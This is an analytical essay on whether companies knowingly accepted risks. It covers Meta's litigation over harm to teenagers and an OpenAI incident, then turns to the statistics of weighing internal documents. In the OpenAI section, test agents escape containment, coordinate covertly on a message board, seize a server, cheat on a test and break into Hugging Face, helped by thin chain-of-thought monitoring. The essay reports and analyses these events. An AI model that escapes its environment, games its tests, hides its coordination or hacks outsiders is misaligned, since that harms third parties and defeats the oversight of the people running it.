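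The argument over causation is harder to resolve. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. He adjusted for other influences that the survey covered, but it could not cover them all, and some teenagers may turn to their phones because they are already unhappy. His estimate also covers all social media, not only Meta's platforms. American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, and Biedscheid accepted that other companies shared the blame.

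Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid thought their analysis too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, including what doctors and teachers had seen. He and the experts could both be right, since a judge in a civil case can find that something is probably a cause long before scientists would call it established. Causation also matters less in deciding whether a firm deliberately accepted a risk than in deciding whether it owes compensation. An executive who believes a product is likely to injure children and sells it unchanged has accepted the risk, even if later studies prove him wrong.

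### The incentive to stop asking

One of Meta's own studies might have helped show whether Facebook causes harm. In Project Mercury, in 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who quit for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Such an experiment is better evidence of cause than a survey because the researchers change people's behaviour instead of just recording it.

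The school districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work and dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative". That objection is scientifically reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and so report that they do. But a flaw in a study is usually a reason to run a better one. No court has yet found that managers stopped because they expected another bad result, but if they did, they came closer to wilful blindness than Ethyl's directors, who kept paying for research that reassured them.

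Project Mercury took place before Haugen's leak and the trials, so fear of juries cannot be the whole explanation. There is some evidence that legal caution later restricted what executives saw. In a 2023 chat shown to the Oakland jury, Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical teen safety information before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The lawyers may have had a proper reason, such as protecting users' privacy. But such redactions could also protect a company, because punitive damages under rules such as California's depend on what senior people knew. Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency when he testified.

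Doing no internal research might have spared Meta only part of its liability. Half of what Meta owes K.G.M. is compensation for negligence, which it could have owed even without the research, because jurors could ask what it should have known. The other half is punitive damages, where the research probably hurt Meta. A company with no research would also be harder to sue. The New Mexico jury punished Meta for misleading users, which a company can avoid either by not finding out about a danger or by telling people about it. Publishing the research would be better for the public, but doing none costs less and is less likely to lead to another lawsuit.

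Biedscheid's order deals with part of the problem. Meta must keep its data library open to outside researchers, and university review boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies. But outsiders cannot easily change Instagram for half its users and compare them with the rest, which Meta can do at will. In Project Daisy, Meta ran such tests on hiding "like" counts. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a case study from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, set out to examine how internal research could fill gaps in the evidence on teenagers' mental health. To preserve that source of evidence, lawmakers could require large platforms to run and publish certain studies, so that a company would gain nothing by avoiding the research.

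### What the jurors add

Historians of tobacco and leaded gasoline had to infer much of what executives believed from old papers. The Los Angeles jurors watched Zuckerberg answer hostile questions under oath, and the second New Mexico jury saw recorded testimony from him and from Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer. Both sides could call witnesses and put documents in context. A jury's finding of malice by clear and convincing evidence after such a trial, as in Los Angeles, is better evidence of intent than a journalist's selection of memos. But the two March verdicts are not fully independent, since the cases overlapped and the plaintiffs had access to many of the same files.

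The second New Mexico jury was the most specific, because it ruled on 29 statements one at a time. Schuettler (2026) reported in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* that the jury rejected some of the state's claims about the removal of harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. That makes its other answers more credible, since it was evidently not just punishing an unpopular company. But an executive who lied in 2018 about an investigation of app developers may have known nothing about Instagram's research on teenagers. The 26 findings support a pattern of deception about privacy and moderation, but they are weak evidence on whether anyone chose to put children at risk.

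Judge Kessler's tobacco decision was more useful to historians than the March verdicts because she named individuals and explained her reasons in detail, while the verdicts consist of ticked boxes and sums of money. The verdicts are consistent with a company whose leaders knowingly put growth ahead of children's safety, but also with one in which most of the danger arose through drift and a few senior people then chose not to correct it. The evidence on recommendations and filters fits the second description somewhat better. To know how high in the company those choices were made, one would need the messages in which executives discussed ending the pause on filters and whatever they wrote to one another after the 2019 test.

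## OpenAI: the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Jurors in the Meta cases could read internal messages and watch executives answer questions under oath. No jury has yet heard evidence about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing them. Most of what outsiders know about the OpenAI staff's decisions comes from the company itself, which has described its agents' behaviour in much more detail than its employees'. Its account still includes three occasions before the break-in when staff noticed something wrong and the testing went on or soon resumed. The New York Times has also reported an earlier warning to executives.

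### Who knew what, and when

AI agents are systems that use an AI model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Many got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. They also got into accounts belonging to customers of two other services. Nobody had told them to do this. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, so the direct harm was small compared with that from cigarettes or ignition switches.

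Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and its shorter statement of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The "message board" was an internal server where agents had discovered they could leave notes for one another, although they were supposed to work alone.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said |
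| June 27 | Security staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test, who were using the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Security staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
| July 7 | Staff knew about the July 5 takeover | They restarted the hacking tests |
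| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff did not notice | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had hacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the hack had affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert led security staff to the hacking test | They began stopping it about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Staff connected their agents to the break-in | They told Hugging Face |
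| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement to the public | |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside researchers published reports | |

OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July 5 incident, although one team at the company had seen it in late May and security staff had come across it on June 27. The leaders' staff brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6, and agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later.

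### The warning to executives

On September 29 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. Gary Marcus, a critic of the company, quotes the main points in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no security measures. The reporters had seen messages, so the story does not depend only on the employees' memories.

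This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's leaders deliberately accepted a risk, because the warning reached senior people, who gave the schedule as their reason for continuing. It also resembles the battery company's imaginary memo, "schedule holds", and raises the same questions. An executive told that monitoring is thin knows much less than one told that agents are escaping and may attack other companies. It also matters which executives replied, when, and about which tests.

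Marcus predicted that the Times's headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the agents, and compared the affair to the Ford Pinto. That comparison calls for caution, because the most famous Pinto memo is widely misread. OpenAI did not mention the emails in its technical report, published a month before the Times story, but it conceded that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

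The signs of other warnings are vaguer. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to such an incident. The employee could have meant anything from a blocked request to a real escape, and the IAPS account is second-hand.

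### The record read both ways

The late May sighting is fairly easy to explain as drift. OpenAI wrote that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. It began to write rules for such behaviour only after the break-in, setting out when staff must report it to their superiors and who may halt a test. Without those rules, a researcher who saw agents behaving oddly could have mentioned it to a colleague and taken it no further.

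But on May 26, other agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and wrote files to the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. If the team saw that activity too, it had a specific warning that agents were misusing outsiders' accounts on Hugging Face, the company that agents attacked about six weeks later. If the team passed that warning to an executive, the warning would be evidence of deliberate risk acceptance.

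On June 27, staff considered whether to stop a test and advised against stopping it. They knew that agents were using the message board and a shared server to move through the network. But the test was meant to measure how well agents could hack, so staff may have taken signs of hacking as signs that the test was working. That would be an early stage of what Vaughan calls normalization of deviance. On-call staff seldom set company policy, so under California's rule on punitive damages, their advice would probably not count against OpenAI unless a senior manager approved it.

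The restart on July 7 is harder to attribute to drift. Two days earlier, security staff had discovered that agents had taken over an internal server, and somebody then let more agents use a rebuilt version of it. That person may have believed the problem was fixed. Staff had found the flaw, closed it and reported it to the software's developer, much as NASA's engineers fixed one cause of O-ring damage and flew again. But the agents had found a flaw that nobody knew about, which was a good reason to expect them to find another. A court would want to know whether anyone pointed this out before the restart.

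Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI already had a system for checking its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. It used the system mainly on agents that write code for its staff, and much less on research tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

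OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this effect only after the break-in, while Ford's engineers had tested some of their fixes for the Pinto before the car went on sale, so the cases differ even if OpenAI's remedy was as inexpensive as Ford's. It is less clear what OpenAI's executives knew about monitoring. If the two employees asked for monitoring on these tests and an executive refused in order to meet a release date, that would resemble Ford's decision in 1971 to put off protecting its fuel tanks. If monitoring research tests was one item on a long list that nobody had got round to, drift is the better explanation.

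OpenAI's behaviour after July 19 is mostly in its favour. It told Hugging Face within about a day and the public within two, far sooner than GM reported its ignition switch defect. But Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI could not have kept its part secret for long. The last copy of the models involved was still running on July 29. By then OpenAI had blocked the hacking test and cut off most of its agents' routes to the internet, so the delay in shutting down that copy is weak evidence of carelessness.

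David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI and says he led the writing of its safety reports, offers a more general explanation in The Atlantic. He argues that the company's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his essay. This sounds like drift, with staff patching each failure and waiting for the next, though an executive who agreed with Robinson would be practically certain of some failure, like the battery maker with its 500,000 packs. The executive might answer that a company learns from small failures how to prevent large ones. That defence is reasonable if the failures stay inside the company, but much weaker if they damage somebody else's systems.

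### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but may not yet be able to prove.

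OpenAI does not dispute that it switched off some safeguards on purpose. It says it needed to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a legitimate reason, because a developer that doesn't know how well its model can hack cannot judge what protection the public needs. But this reasoning depends on the test environment containing the agents. Each time staff saw agents get out, the risk became harder to justify, provided the people who chose the safeguards heard about it.

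Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The phrase covers both deliberate risk acceptance, in which the company understood the signs, and drift, in which it did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is similarly ambiguous, reporting that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Bonta could win without establishing what any executive knew, because California courts have not required proof of intent under the Unfair Competition Law, though a judge setting penalties considers how wilful the misconduct was.

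He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed. If both figures count the same kind of event, he is making the serious charge that OpenAI did not disclose more than 50 incidents. But the total does not establish what executives knew before July. After the break-in, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour it had overlooked. If that search turned up most of the 80 incidents, nobody could have acted on them in June. But if staff had already logged a few dozen by then, the restart on July 7 would look reckless.

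Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on September 30. He alleges that OpenAI has responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If Bonta is right, the state has seen few or no internal messages, and he is inferring "knowingly" from public sources. Limited answers seven weeks after a subpoena are also poor evidence of guilt, because companies with little to hide often resist broad demands for documents.

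Bonta's complaint is inexact in saying that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on July 19 began the investigation that identified its agents. The report is also more damaging than Bonta's version, because it records that security staff knew by July 5 that agents had taken over a server.

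The penalty could be small. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person who read a misleading statement about safety, as the second New Mexico jury did with Meta's statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests its models, either of which could cost much more.

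### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Other labs have had similar incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Meta model, told to hack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website had the same name. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models hacked outside companies. In all of these cases, a contractor called Irregular had mistakenly left the models with access to the internet. So OpenAI's models may not be unusually dangerous. Ford's recall staff made a somewhat similar argument, that the Pinto was only the worst of several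 bad cars. But the comparison with other labs does not address the complaint about ignored alerts, unless staff at Meta and Anthropic had also watched agents escape and then carried on.

The independent report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the sighting in May, and they concentrated on the period from July 7. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not check OpenAI's technical report or see it before publication.

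METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for its experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR stated that nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its decisions during editing. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), Jackson and Ford objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw".

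METR's work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but almost no evidence of what OpenAI's employees knew. Outsiders depend on OpenAI for that. As with the inquiry GM commissioned into its ignition switch, the parts that embarrass the company deserve the most trust. OpenAI published the sighting in May and the advice on June 27, which an outsider would have had little chance of discovering. Its statement that leaders did not know about the message board deserves less trust, because it is more favorable to OpenAI and nobody independent has tested it.

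### Whether "rogue" agents excuse managers

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar argue that people have been describing the affair wrongly. They point out that a model has no independent intent and that its output results from people's decisions. OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and limits. An investigator who starts by asking why the agents misbehaved may end up treating the break-in as novel and unforeseeable, which is the defence a company would want. Nguyen and her colleagues would rather start with managers' decisions and with conventional safeguard failures, for which the law already holds companies responsible.

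They are right about the main point. Agents did not decide to restart the tests on July 7 or to leave research tests with little monitoring. Calling an agent "rogue" also makes it sound like a disobedient junior employee, whose acts seldom expose a company to punitive damages in California. A company should not get the same protection for software it built and chose to run.

Their account of the warnings is less reliable. They label the late May sighting "ignored" and the June 27 alert "overridden". OpenAI wrote only that a team observed the activity in May. It has not explained what the team did next, and the team could have ignored a warning only if it recognized the activity as one. In June, staff investigated the alert, found its source and judged that the test could continue. That may have been a bad judgement, but "overridden" suggests staff dismissed the alert without considering it.

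Nguyen and colleagues also say that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the June board. METR counted those on a different board, between July 8 and 13. Security staff may have seen something far less alarming on June 27, so the mistake makes their decision look worse than the evidence supports.

Studying the agents' behaviour does not necessarily help the company either. Bonta uses it against OpenAI, arguing that the company knew its models were unpredictable and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. OpenAI has reported, from a later review of old records, that attempts to cheat and to probe computer systems became more common during the training of the model mainly responsible for the break-in. If a researcher had graphed that increase in June and shown it to a manager, the graph would be among the best evidence against OpenAI, but an investigator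 who refused to discuss misalignment might never ask for it.

Nguyen and colleagues find it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Both could be true, and as with Harley Copp at Ford, the researchers' account would be more convincing if other witnesses or documents supported it.

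### The missing documents

Several internal records, if they exist and a court obtains them, could settle much of this:

- **The two employees' emails and the executives' replies.** A reply in which an executive accepted that unmonitored agents might attack outsiders, and kept to the release date anyway, would be strong evidence of conscious disregard. A reply to a general complaint about security would prove much less.
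- **Anything the late May team wrote about what it saw.** The list of recipients may matter more than the contents.
- **The on-call notes from June 27.** They could reveal whether anyone considered that agents might reach systems outside OpenAI, and why staff thought it safe to continue.
- **The approval to restart on July 7.** A signed assessment of the remaining risk would identify who accepted it and what they knew. If nobody had to sign anything, that would favour drift.
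- **Decisions about where to use chain-of-thought monitoring.** OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether safeguards are adequate, may have discussed leaving research tests out. A cost estimate would be especially useful.
- **A dated list of the 80 or more losses of control.** It should include when staff first noticed each one, as well as when it happened.

OpenAI may withhold some of its later analysis. After the break-in, it hired outside lawyers and retained experts to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and it could claim privilege over their work. It would have more trouble withholding routine messages from May, June and early July, when most of the people writing them had no reason to expect a lawsuit.

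## Which evidence separates the two explanations

A document helps to separate deliberate risk acceptance from drift only if it is more likely to exist under one explanation than under the other. If a court obtains OpenAI's internal messages, some will probably look terrible, but that alone would settle little. NASA's files also contained terrible-looking phrases, and the people who wrote them seem to have believed the shuttle was safe.

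### How much a document should count

Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, put the standard rule for weighing legal evidence into words:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In these cases, the prior odds are the odds of deliberate risk acceptance versus drift before seeing the document. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the document if people accepted the risk, divided by the probability of finding it if they drifted. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the document.

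For a starting point, one could borrow Grabosky's count of two calculated cases out of 17. That gives prior odds of 2 to 15, or a probability of about 12%. The table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic:

| Invented evidence | Probability if deliberate | Probability if drift | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of deliberate acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning somewhere in the files | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 to 15 | 17% |
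| A specific warning to an executive, followed by a public denial | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 20 to 15 | 57% |

A general warning from inside a firm does little to separate the two explanations, since most large organizations employ somebody who has said that something might go wrong. A public denial that contradicts private statements is stronger evidence of deliberate risk acceptance, because people who have drifted tend to say the same thing in public as in private.

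The final probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Grabosky's count is compatible with true shares from 1% to 36%, and across that range the same ratio of 10 gives final probabilities from 9% to 85%. His count may also be too low for this purpose, because a manager can knowingly accept a danger without carefully weighing anything.

Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. On the invented figures, the ratio for a file with no general warning is 0.1 to 0.4, or one quarter, so finding no warning would shift the odds more than finding one. This holds only if the file is complete, and Viscusi's experiments give some reason to doubt that for cost-benefit analyses.

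The 0.05 in the table is the chance of finding this evidence if the company drifted. The chance that the company drifted, given this evidence, is still 43% on these figures. Mortera and Dawid call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. Their example is the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of murdering her two babies. A medical expert testified that the chance of both dying naturally was 1 in 73 million, which sounds like the chance that she was innocent. But mothers very rarely murder two babies, so the jurors needed to compare the two explanations. An appeal court later quashed her conviction.

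### Seven tests

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real companies. We can still ask the same questions about each record and judge roughly how much the answers should change the odds. "Not shown" in the table means the evidence is missing, not that the answer is no.

| Test | Tobacco | Leaded gasoline | ExxonMobil | *Challenger* | Ford Pinto | GM switch | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
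| Did a warning reach someone with the power to stop? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not NASA's top officials | Yes | Not shown for top managers | Yes, on filters | Reportedly, on monitoring |
| Was it specific? | Yes | Yes in the plants, less so on exhaust | On warming, not on any project | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2007 | On some features | Unclear for executives |
| Did private and public statements diverge? | Yes | On alternatives | Yes | Mostly no | Not shown | From 2012 | Yes, juries found | Alleged |
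| Did the organization hide or destroy information? | Both | It controlled research reports | It kept memos private but published research | Not before the launch | Not shown | It hid the defect from 2012 | Alleged | Alleged |
| Did managers refuse a cheap remedy? | Not proved | Disputed | No cheap one existed | They refused a delay | Yes | Yes, but staff saw only a nuisance | They ended a pause on filters | Reportedly |
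| Did safety standards move after each warning? | No | Little sign | No | Yes | In the recall office | Staff misjudged the danger early | Not shown | Possibly |
| Did dissenters suffer for it? | Possibly | Industry threatened an outside critic | Not shown | Managers overruled them | Disputed | Not shown | Not shown | Disputed |

The number of yeses does not show which explanation fits, partly because a yes on moving standards favours drift, while a yes on most other questions favours deliberate acceptance. The answers also need details that do not fit in a table. For example, refusing a cheap remedy is strong evidence of deliberate acceptance only if the person who refused it knew what it was for, as Ford's executives did and GM's engineers in 2005 apparently did not.

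A gap between private and public statements is probably the most useful sign of knowledge, and it separates the cigarette makers from NASA more clearly than anything else in the table. It is less useful as a sign of choice, as ExxonMobil's record illustrates. The treatment of dissenters is the weakest test, because people who sincerely think a colleague is wrong may also overrule him, exclude him from meetings and eventually get rid of him. It would be a much better test if a manager had punished someone for writing down a particular hazard and told the others not to repeat it.

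### Documents that depend on one another

The figure of 1 in 73 million at Clark's trial was itself wrong. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that the expert squared the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,500. Squaring is correct only if the deaths were independent, but two children in the same family share genes and a home.

Company documents are seldom independent either. Suppose a test engineer at the battery company sends a vice-president a damaging memo, an assistant summarizes it for a meeting, and the minutes repeat the summary. A lawyer now has three documents, and each might deserve a ratio of 10 if it were the only one. Multiplying them gives 1,000, which would turn prior odds of 2 to 15 into a probability above 99%. But once the memo exists, the summary and the minutes would probably exist whether or not the vice-president accepted the danger. The correct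 calculation for two documents, A and B, is:

combined ratio = ratio for A × (probability of B given A, if deliberate ÷ probability of B given A, if drift)

For the assistant's summary, the part in brackets is close to one, so the three documents together are little stronger as evidence than the first alone. The same applies to the invented evidence above, because a company whose executive received a specific warning will nearly always have general warnings in its files too. Finding both therefore leaves the ratio near 10, not 15.

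A document's dependence on another can also make it more valuable. The vice-president would not have replied to the engineer without the memo, but a reply such as "stop shipping" or "please don't put this in an email" could be better evidence than the memo.

### Searching a large archive

Lawyers and journalists find most of their documents by looking for them, which changes what a find is worth. Suppose one document in a million contains a sentence that looks damning but is innocent, such as a sour joke or an official term like NASA's "catastrophe". An archive of five million documents would contain five of these on average, and the chance of at least one is:

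1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000 ≈ 0.993

So a determined searcher would find a damning-looking sentence in 99.3% of such archives even if every company had merely drifted. If a company that deliberately accepted a risk were certain to have one, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.993, or about 1.007. Finding such a sentence would therefore be almost no evidence of deliberate acceptance, however bad it looked in court.

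Real archives can be larger than this, and GM's inquiry gathered one about eight times as large. *Exploiting the "video game craze"*, a study of cigarette marketing, searched nearly 15 million tobacco documents and found 293 relevant ones. The first keyword searches for *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris, produced more than 40,000 results. Unlike a lawyer's opening statement, both studies describe how they narrowed down what they found.

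The number of seemingly incriminating sentences in an archive is more informative than the existence of one. If innocent sentences of this kind were independent and occurred once in a million documents, an archive of five million would contain twelve or more only about once in 180 times. But nobody knows the true rate, and the sentences are not independent because one sarcastic engineer can write a dozen of them.

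Mortera and Dawid argue that police searches of DNA databases do not have the same problem, contrary to the US National Research Council's 1996 recommendation that experts discount a match according to the size of the database. The search rules out everyone in the database who does not match, so finding a single match slightly strengthens the case against that person. An archive search does not have this effect, because only one company is under suspicion and reading a million unremarkable emails does not rule out any other suspect.

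A reader can correct for a selective search by reading each document alongside the ones around it. The researchers on the Philip Morris study arranged their documents in a timeline, and when one was ambiguous, they searched for the people and projects it mentioned. Litigants stamp consecutive numbers on the pages they hand over, so a researcher can also check the pages on either side. The surrounding documents may show that an alarming memo was routine, as they did for some of NASA's, or that a reassuring memo came a week after somebody asked for reassurance.

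Another correction is to choose documents by a rule fixed in advance. If a random sample of the battery company's weekly reports contains "schedule holds" in one report out of three, finding the phrase in the report that mentioned the fault is very weak evidence. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)* followed written rules, and when its two authors independently classified the same 36 randomly chosen documents, they agreed on 89% of the overall classifications. Up to 1990, they also excused doubts about whether the world was warming, and up to 1995, doubts about whether people were the cause. Among documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones accepted human-caused warming but only 12% of the newspaper columns did, a gap too large to come from a few unrepresentative sentences.

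ExxonMobil complained that the study covered less than 3% of the available columns. Supran and Oreskes replied that at most 4% took any position on human-caused warming, and they extended the analysis to 1,448 advertisements. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report that described possible warming of 1.7 to 3.3°C and warned that governments might restrict fossil fuels. The report partly fills a gap in the evidence about what Mobil knew before it paid for sceptical columns, though it also stressed "considerable scientific uncertainty".

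The most valuable correction would be to compare the files of firms that caused harm with those of firms that faced similar dangers and hurt nobody. If engineers at the second group wrote just as many alarming memos, the memos are poor evidence for either explanation. Firms that hurt nobody are rarely sued, so their files stay closed. A court could allow a partial comparison by ordering a company to produce the same department's papers on a product that did not fail.

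None of this recovers records a company has destroyed. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, which draws on about 1,000 documents, describes its findings as probably conservative because cigarette makers had a history of destroying papers. A search can therefore exaggerate a company's guilt if it kept everything, or understate it if it did not.

### Judging after the harm

People who know the outcome read even a complete file differently. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony. In the scenario, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch it through the winter, in case ice or debris caught under it and dammed the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a preventable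 flood was above 10%.

In one experiment, 25 students saw a planning hearing held before any flood, and another 51 saw a trial held after one, with the same six witnesses. The trial group had to judge the city's decision not to hire an operator by what the city could have known at the time. Only 24% of the hearing group would have hired an operator, but 57% of the trial group held the city responsible for not hiring one. For about half of the trial group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The warning made no real difference, as 56% of those who heard it found against the city, compared with 58% of those who did not.

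The participants were students who decided alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof, so the gap might be smaller for real juries. The researchers also note that the error could lie partly in foresight, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized.

Some of the shift may be reasonable. The students' most popular estimates of the annual flood risk were 5% and 15%. Someone who thought these equally likely would put the risk at 10%. A flood in the bridge's first winter is three times as probable under the higher figure, so after one, the same person should raise the estimate to 12.5%, which is enough to justify the operator. The law still forbids this reasoning when the question is what the city should have known beforehand. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence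 about the earlier decision. An outcome is often evidence of how dangerous something was, but it is much weaker evidence of what a manager believed.

The experiment asked students about negligence, not about whether city officials had known a flood was coming. But a reader who finds a disaster obvious in retrospect may well move from "they should have known" to "they must have known" and mistake drift for deliberate acceptance. Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to help. Earlier studies had more success when they made people write down reasons events might have turned out differently. An investigator could go further by mixing the documents with those of a harmless project and showing them to engineers who have not heard about the accident.

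### Choosing not to know

An executive who suspects bad news may arrange not to receive it. The files then contain no warning. By the arithmetic above, that absence counts as evidence for drift, even though it resulted from a choice.

Dana, Weber and Kuang created this situation in the laboratory for *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). One participant chose between two payments, A and B, which also determined what an anonymous stranger received:

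| Choice | Chooser receives | Stranger receives if interests conflict | Stranger receives if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with a stranger's, 74% chose option B, which paid them $5 instead of $6. In another version, they knew only that two sets of payments to the stranger were equally likely, and they could click a button to find out for free which one applied. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among choosers whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, the share choosing B fell to 37%.

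Some people may have stayed ignorant only because they couldn't be bothered to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore had students open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. Of those who had the choice, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. Only 54 students took part, and half of them were strangers who made no choice. But Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, had avoided the information. The share ranged from 16% to 73%.

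Nearly half of executives would not necessarily do the same. Grossman and Hua note that inattention and poor reasoning may explain a sizable portion of these choices, and that people avoid information more often when ignorance is the default. Ignorance is the default when nobody has commissioned a safety test. Spiekermann adds that some participants may think fairness obliges them to make a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. Those participants would be sincerely following a lenient rule, though he also thinks people have a duty to find out important facts when doing so is easy.

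These participants knew there was an even chance that A would cost a stranger $4, which legally resembles recklessness more than innocence. But under the Supreme Court's test in the deep fryer case, wilful blindness requires a deliberate action to avoid the truth. Someone who leaves a button alone might not meet that test, but someone who opens a folder labelled "do not reveal" might, and a company can usually choose which of the two its conduct will resemble.

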